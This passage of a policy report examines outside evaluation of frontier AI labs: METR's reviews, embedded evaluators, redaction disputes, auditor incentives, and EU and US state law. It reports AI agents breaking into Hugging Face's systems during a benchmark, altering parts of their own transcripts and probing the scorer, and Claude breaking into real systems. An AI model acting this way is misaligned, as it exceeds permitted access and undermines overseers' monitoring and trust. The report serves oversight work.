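Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

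These judgements are compatible, because a model with harmful aims poses little risk of catastrophe if it is not capable enough to carry them out. But this reassurance holds only until a more capable model is built, whereas good evidence about a model's aims might also help in judging successors trained in the same way. METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after the report's cut-off date, and Anthropic had built Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

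Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore much weaker evidence that the risk was low, since they might have reached the same conclusion if it had been higher.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone who read only the public version could not have known. The examples probably did not change the overall verdict, because it depended mainly on the models' limited abilities. For a more capable model, whose safety depended more on monitoring, the same examples could change the verdict.

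METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers did not run tests, search logs or question staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

### Evidence from outside the lab

METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence from elsewhere persuaded it that the conclusion was right.

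Public use of a model provides some of this outside evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not been publicly deployed. Model 2 has no public users whose experience could confirm or contradict what Anthropic says about it. An evaluator therefore needs more from the lab to be as confident about an internal model as about a public one.

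Anthropic has since offered more. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would get company computers, workspace, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In November, METR published two studies based on deep access to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October review covered a different risk, so the two reviews do not give a clean comparison of light and deep access. Still, METR could now question a specific judgement by Anthropic as well as the general strength of its case.

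Deeper access also made it harder for METR to show its evidence. The October review appeared without redactions, but Anthropic heavily redacted the broader November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the confidential information it removed could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

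METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but the redactions left readers more dependent on its judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) why this matters more in AI than in fields with established audits. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and labs do not make claims about this in a standard form that outsiders can check. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about what they saw, and other researchers cannot help resolve the disagreement if they never see the evidence.

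### Refusals that stay private

These engagements probably give too favourable a picture of the access evaluators get, because the labs agreed to them, largely decided their timing and helped set their scope. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's requirement to report serious safety incidents, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to allow it. To its credit, OpenAI opened itself to criticism over an embarrassing failure, but it had already disclosed the breach by then. A lab with a problem that outsiders don't know about can choose not to invite anyone to investigate.

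Evaluators may not say publicly that a lab has denied them access. In the replies to *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee guessed that if METR lacked access to an unannounced model, it would complain privately to the lab and wait until release to say so publicly. The employee also guessed that METR would tell the government if the missing access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe. The essay's author thought evaluators had a good reason to keep quiet about special access they do have, because other groups would ask for it too and make it more trouble for labs to grant. Another reader answered that a lab can easily ignore such requests.

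The same METR employee wrote that METR does not use all the access it is allowed and does not ask for all the access it could get. An outsider comparing engagements therefore can't assume that a lab refused access whenever an evaluator went without it.

A lab can also leave out evidence by accident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three. In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

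## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluator

In nearly all of these engagements, the lab chose its evaluator and was free to invite someone else next time. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to judge the lab leniently, even if it takes no fee. Nobody has measured how much this incentive distorts AI evaluations. The best evidence on how much it can distort an audit, and on what reduces the distortion, comes from factories in western India.

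### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants and changed the rules for about half of them, selected at random.

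Those plants could no longer pick their auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements, a step known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, and most of the cut came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the incentives themselves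 made a difference.

The experiment cannot show which change did the most good, because the plants got random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks together.

### How much of this would work for AI labs

Back-checking worked in Gujarat because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again. Cotra notes that there is no settled way to measure the risk that an AI model will escape human control. A second team could rerun an evaluator's tests or reread a sample of its transcripts. That would catch an evaluator who misreported what happened, but probably not one who interpreted ambiguous evidence in the lab's favour.

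Suppose an auditor gains 10 from a false report, because it keeps the client happy, and loses 60 if caught. If back-checkers repeat one reading in five and always spot a false one, the expected penalty for lying is 12, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly. If they spot only half of the false ones, the expected penalty drops to 6, which is less than the gain from lying. AI evaluators would need more frequent checks or heavier penalties to make up for weaker measurements.

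Random assignment is also harder for frontier labs than it was in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could do much the same job. Very few organisations can assess a frontier lab's internal systems, and a lottery might send a team that specialises in biological weapons to examine how a lab monitors its agents. It would also lose the experience teams gain with a lab, which matters because a team can need three visits to learn what a name in the transcripts refers to. Letting someone other than the lab pick from a short list of qualified teams would be more workable.

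The central pool transfers most easily because it works with any number of auditors. But METR would gain little from it, since it takes no fee from labs. Labs have power over METR because they control its access to their models, and a pool would not change that unless whoever runs it could also decide which evaluators get access.

Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which is presumably why honest reports led to cleaner plants. Few AI evaluators report to anyone with that kind of power over a lab. They rely mostly on publication to put pressure on the lab, so whoever can edit the report controls much of its effect.

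### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. A regulator, not the bank, employs those supervisors, although American national banks pay for their supervision through fees to the regulator, an arrangement much like Gujarat's pool.

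Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues. Stan (2026) mentions in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test models during training. This could fill a gap, because the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, and testing only before a release would have missed it.

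The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, answered on 18 September with a letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asks for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces that the lab's own assessors have;
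- access to the company's board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators at each lab, with different specialities and points of view.

The coalition includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Organisations like these are obvious candidates for the work, so they have an interest in good terms. But using several evaluators, as the coalition requests, would also help the public, because two teams with the same evidence can contradict each other. This is about the closest the field can currently get to a back-check.

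### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

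Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture also makes money from Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff trained on Claude. Some of those staff install Claude in clients' systems. The companies also sell a joint offering that puts Claude Code at the centre of a client's software development, and are developing others for banks, hospitals and governments. Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code is to Accenture's own developers. The announcement doesn't say whether Accenture resells access to Claude, but Accenture would clearly lose work if a report frightened businesses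 away from it.

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's auditor independence rules, an accounting firm generally may not audit a company with which it has a direct business relationship, although it may audit one if it is only an ordinary customer. Under a similar rule, Accenture's use of Claude Code would probably be acceptable, but the joint offerings would not be.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can reasonably claim to meet that standard, because its yearly revenue is around $70 billion and Anthropic's business can be only a small part of it. Accenture also has OpenAI as a customer, and announced a similar partnership with it days before the Claude one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture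 for partner scale* (2025). But the people who write the evaluation will work for Faculty, and a client that pays for years of embedded work could matter a great deal to one unit of Accenture.

Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year. By comparison, METR's August funding update reports about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator. If the Accenture plan goes ahead as announced, much of the new capacity to evaluate frontier labs will be inside a company that sells their products.

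Evaluators would depend less on Anthropic if it paid the same money into a common fund. The labs themselves are currently the most likely to run one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. A fund jointly controlled by three labs would be less independent than Gujarat's, but still better than direct payment, because no single lab could punish an evaluator by cutting off its funding.

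### The dispute over publication

Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluator's published report says or omits. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two people familiar with the private talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

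The sources said the labs held this position until at least 5 October. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this picture, according to Stan's summary of their replies. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied that it wanted to sign off on entire reports. Its normal practice is to take out confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

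Anthropic concedes a good deal in its reply. Accenture is presumably one of the new firms, in which case Anthropic chose it, pays it and can hold back its reports. Anthropic's stated reason is fair, since newcomers do make mistakes about how a lab works, but a right to comment on drafts would deal with those. METR made minor changes to its October review of Anthropic's risk report after hearing the company's comments, and it could have done so without Anthropic's approval.

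Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the Reuters story. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's November reports on Anthropic give the terms more exactly. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms are close to those of METR's pilot in the spring, when the four labs involved approved which non-public evidence could appear but had no editorial control. The dispute therefore seems to have left METR's terms roughly unchanged, but evaluators without its track record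 have more to lose from it.

Amodei promised freedom to publish "key findings", and the November terms satisfy that promise as worded. But they leave Anthropic in control of the evidence behind the findings, and Anthropic redacted much of it.

Even so, an evaluator that can publish its conclusions can correct a lab in public. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had the right to redact those figures but let METR print them.

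### Why rivals' secrets get in the way

Labs fear that evaluators who work inside one lab will carry its methods to another. Reuters reports that two precautions are under discussion: having lab employees observe evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

The fear is reasonable. The next-best model limits what a lab can charge, so the lab earns less if a rival learns a technique that lets it catch up. Charnock and colleagues add that embedded evaluators are likely to learn things nobody meant to show them, by overhearing conversations or seeing systems outside the scope of the review.

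The same piece of information can be both a secret and a sign of danger, as one of Reuters' sources said from experience with the labs. If a lab finds that its newest model can design training runs almost unaided, a rival would want to know how the lab got there. The public would need to know as well, because Amodei himself wants to slow this kind of progress. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That reason may be about safety as well as commerce, since faster rivals could make the whole field more dangerous, but readers cannot tell how much each counted.

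A ban on working at two labs could do little harm or a great deal, depending on whether it covers individuals or organisations. If it applies to individuals, METR can keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. If it applies to organisations, METR could not repeat its spring pilot, which assessed four companies over the same month. The public would lose comparisons between labs, which are among the few things an outside evaluator can offer that no lab can produce for itself. Because there are so few capable evaluators, some labs might also be left without one.

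Observers also have a drawback, because employees are unlikely to confide in an evaluator with a colleague from the legal department in the room. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an onsite reviewer things in an informal chat that they would not put in writing, including worries they have not raised with their managers. An observer who watches only what evaluators do with the most sensitive systems would discourage fewer of these conversations.

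A gentler precaution is a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not take a job with a competitor of the lab. For one year after supervising a bank, some senior American bank examiners may not accept paid work from it. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to leave for a rival at any time. The bank examiners' ban is a law, however. A cooling-off period that exists only in an evaluator's contract might be unenforceable in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, because the state refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from changing jobs.

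Hackers are a separate worry from people who change jobs. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Such incidents are a good reason for evaluators to work on a lab's premises and computers, where they don't have to send credentials or data over the internet.

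Labs could test each other instead of using outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to do this, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. A rival has the skills and, unlike a paid consultant, a strong incentive to find faults. But it also has an incentive to exaggerate them, and a lab would be especially reluctant to show a rival its training methods. Mutual testing therefore suits finished models better than a lab's internal systems.

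### Doubts about the evaluators themselves

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading labs. Critics have also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. Friendship with a lab's staff might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous might make it too harsh.

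Curi gives two examples of close ties. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. By that account, the investigator was not married to a board member during the investigation, but the conflict could arise in future work. METR's policy is to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. People from the labs and the safety field say that their community has always been small, and that former lab employees are well suited to judging what models can do.

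This defence is partly fair, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where to look. The risk depends partly on what a former employee keeps. One who still owns shares fails Anthropic's own test of independence, because a bad report could lower their value. Moves from evaluator to lab may be a bigger problem, because someone who hopes for a well-paid job at a lab has a reason to be lenient while evaluating it. A cooling-off period that covers the evaluated lab as well as its competitors would reduce that temptation.

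METR has a stronger claim to financial independence. It is funded mostly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

METR still has some indirect links to the labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, has drawn most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. A donor this far removed from an evaluation probably has little influence on it, and METR has many donors, so it can more easily risk offending one. The labs also give METR large amounts of free model use, including about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation alone. METR could pay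 for one such investigation from donations, but it might struggle if every lab began charging for all model use.

The doubts about METR and Accenture differ. METR has personal ties but no paying client, while Accenture has fewer ties to the AI safety community but a large commercial interest in Claude. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has raised a question separate from these ties, which is whether an evaluator has the expertise and uses tests that others can repeat. If others can reproduce an evaluator's results, they don't need to trust it as much.

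Anthropic's mix of evaluators offers some protection, but Anthropic picked all of them. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and in October was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but depends only on their goodwill.

### Terms for an embedded assessment

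Charnock and colleagues break the arrangement down into seven choices and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; those agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access of the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; the lab must explain any refusal |
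| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the lab chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Both sides agree on them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
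| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A senior employee, then the board; later, a government body if other routes fail |

The case for continuous access is that labs keep retraining their models, giving them new tools and moving them into new work, so an assessment in March may be out of date by June. Evaluators already in place also don't have to negotiate a contract after an incident, and they can check whether a fix worked. Where a lab isn't ready for continuous access, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap.

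Long stays, however, risk weakening an evaluator's independence, because people who share an office for a year tend to start seeing things the same way. Bank regulators rotate their senior examiners for this reason. An evaluator could also rotate its staff, although with each rotation it would lose some of the knowledge that makes continuous access worthwhile.

The evaluator would keep editorial control over what it publishes, and the lab would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The lab could not remove a finding because it was unflattering, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. METR's November terms already included this disclosure rule, but they let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. A narrower contract would have to list the kinds of secret the lab could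 redact, such as training methods or an unfixed security flaw, and name someone other than the lab to settle disagreements.

Showing the unredacted report to a board member can make up for some of what readers lose to redaction. No secret leaves the company, and a finding too sensitive to publish can still reach someone with the power to act on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of Anthropic's board, as recipients. They also want the lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. A government body comes last on the list because directors may share the chief executive's view of a risk.

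Even in nuclear safeguards, a state can object to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. But it cannot choose a different agency, whereas an AI lab can currently hire a different evaluator.

Labs that agree to all this take on a legal risk that others avoid. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. An American court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues worry that a voluntary system would punish well-meaning labs and shield those that refuse to take part. They suggest ways to make participation less daunting, such as confidentiality agreements and a chance to respond to the findings before publication. They also mention exit clauses that would let a lab withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause would undo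 much of the arrangement, because a lab could leave whenever a report looked bad, and the public would see only the reports that labs accepted.

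## What the law lets outsiders demand

Evaluators work inside labs only with the labs' consent, but the European Union and three American states have passed laws that bind frontier labs whether or not they agree. Most of the provisions require a lab to document something and then publish it or send it to an official, and very few let anyone inspect a lab directly.

California, New York and Illinois have laws covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties on developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

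| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duties? | Mainly putting a model on the EU market | Internal use for some, release for others | As in California, plus a filing before development | As in New York |
| Who may inspect? | The EU's AI Office or experts it appoints | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor the lab hires |
| What may they see? | Documents, the model, its source code | Nothing beyond what the lab writes | Nothing beyond what the lab writes | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
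| What may the lab withhold? | Little from the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets | Trade secrets and security details in what it publishes | The same | The same, even in the state's copy of the audit report |
| Highest penalty | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
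| In force? | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### The European rules

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 supplies detail that the Act lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A lab that refuses to sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

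The code requires labs to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, a phrase quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. Each lab chooses its own evaluator. It may skip external testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access without defining it. In their earlier paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues explain that the word can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a step change in a model's abilities might call for white-box access. The code doesn't commit labs to that reading. Labs also have some influence over a standard tied to best practice, because a week of API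 access would count as best practice if that were what every lab gave evaluators.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has much stronger rights than a private evaluator. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also order a lab to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A lab that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the underlying rules. At 3% of the $16.3 billion of revenue in Anthropic's share prospectus, that fine would be about $490 million.

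The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. The Commission took more than two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. An evaluator who thinks a lab is hiding something cannot use the powers directly, but a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risk.

### Paperwork in California and New York

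California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can presumably comply by reporting that it used none.

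According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the law would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

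Much of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law. But it gives a lab 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Labs send the reports to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but includes nothing about its models.

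### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's main section, whose requirements include following its own framework, and gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the lab has published. The auditor's report, which the lead auditor signs, must describe any material deviation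 from the rules, assess the lab's internal controls in detail, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

This is a right to see inside a company, and no other American law on frontier models contains one. The right has several weak points.

The auditor measures the lab against a framework that the lab wrote. The Act requires the framework to cover ten subjects but leaves most of the substance to the lab. A lab with an ambitious framework could therefore fail its audit while a less safe lab with an undemanding one passes easily.

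To protect trade secrets or security, the lab may restrict how the auditor works. It can insist on review at its premises and limit note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for model weights. But METR needed AI agents to work through the Hugging Face transcripts, and an auditor who may not copy anything could do a similar analysis only if the lab supplied the tools.

The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The Act forbids making payment depend on the result, but an auditor can still hope for next year's contract, and nobody rechecks the work. The Act bars an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint products with Anthropic would disqualify it as Anthropic's auditor.

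The state has no clear right to the full report. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, the lab may still redact it. The lab must describe the kind of information it removed and why, but an official who doubts the explanation would probably have to go to court.

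The penalty is also a weak deterrent. A lab that skipped its first audit would risk at most $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs at least that much. Bad publicity would probably deter the lab more.

### A lab that keeps its best model in-house

Suppose a lab uses its strongest model only in-house. Its engineers use that model to help write a coding tool, and the lab sells the tool, which runs on an older model.

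In all three states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This lab has deployed only the older model, so it owes the public no transparency report on the stronger one. Its customers might never learn that the stronger model exists.

Other state duties don't depend on release and still apply:

- The lab's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight, and the security of unreleased weights.
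- The lab must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- It must report critical safety incidents, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- In New York and Illinois it must file a disclosure statement. In Illinois, the annual audit must also check how the lab follows its framework for internal use.

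New York's law covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state, so a lab that kept its model in Californian offices and data centres could avoid the law.

A state would learn about the model mainly through the summaries. They are better than nothing, but the lab writes them, chooses what to assess and can propose a different schedule. New York's office has to agree to that schedule, while in California the lab only has to communicate it. Even a punctual lab could be slow to inform the state. With a 15-week wait before public sale, like Mythos Preview's, a lab that sent a summary just before internal use began would send the next only about two weeks before the sale. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests, and only New York's law expressly lets the office share them with other parts of government.

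An Illinois auditor could look at how the lab handles the model but might not get to use it, because the Act grants access to "materials" and doesn't mention models. An auditor could argue that nobody can check a claim about a model's abilities without testing the model. The lab could reply that the audit concerns compliance, and that the records are enough to check that.

The example is harder to decide in Europe. Most of the AI Act's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. The lab would argue that its tool works without the internal model, and the Commission could answer that the tool would not exist without it. The lab's reading seems more natural, and if it is right, the AI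 Office's strong powers do not cover the lab's strongest model.

The result changes if the coding tool runs on the internal model, because customers then use the model through the tool. That probably counts as deployment under the state laws and as putting the model on the market in Europe, even if the lab never sells API access to it. Gated release also counts when partners use the model in their own work, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos, but giving a model to METR for testing does not. Illinois also excludes access that is primarily for "researching" a model, so a lab might avoid a transparency report there by describing its partners as researchers.

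### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law did not require a report of the break-in, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to its narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". That definition covers four categories of incident.

1. *Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.* Nobody was hurt.
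2. *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* The conduct fits, since the law names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The scale does not. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. *A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.* OpenAI's slowness to realise that its own models were responsible looks like a loss of control, but again there was no injury.
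4. *A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.* This category needs no injury, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Only the fourth category is a close call. The agents were taking part in a benchmark meant to test whether models could exploit software flaws. Its designers were not trying to make the agents deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents also altered small parts of some transcripts, and a regulator could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that METR found the agents were mainly trying to work out how the benchmark's scorer worked. The law lets the developer judge first, and a developer that decides wrongly in secret is unlikely to be challenged.

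California's legislators narrowed the definition late in the process. A State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier wording might have covered the breach. A narrow definition may help a regulator avoid missing a serious incident among many reports of minor misbehaviour. But an attack by about 700 agents on another company is hardly minor, and a regulator would want that kind of warning before anyone gets hurt.

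New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. The public would also have learned little from a report, because California's emergency office keeps such reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year from 2027.

### Bills in Congress

Federal audits of frontier labs exist only as proposals. The House has a bill called the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October 2026.

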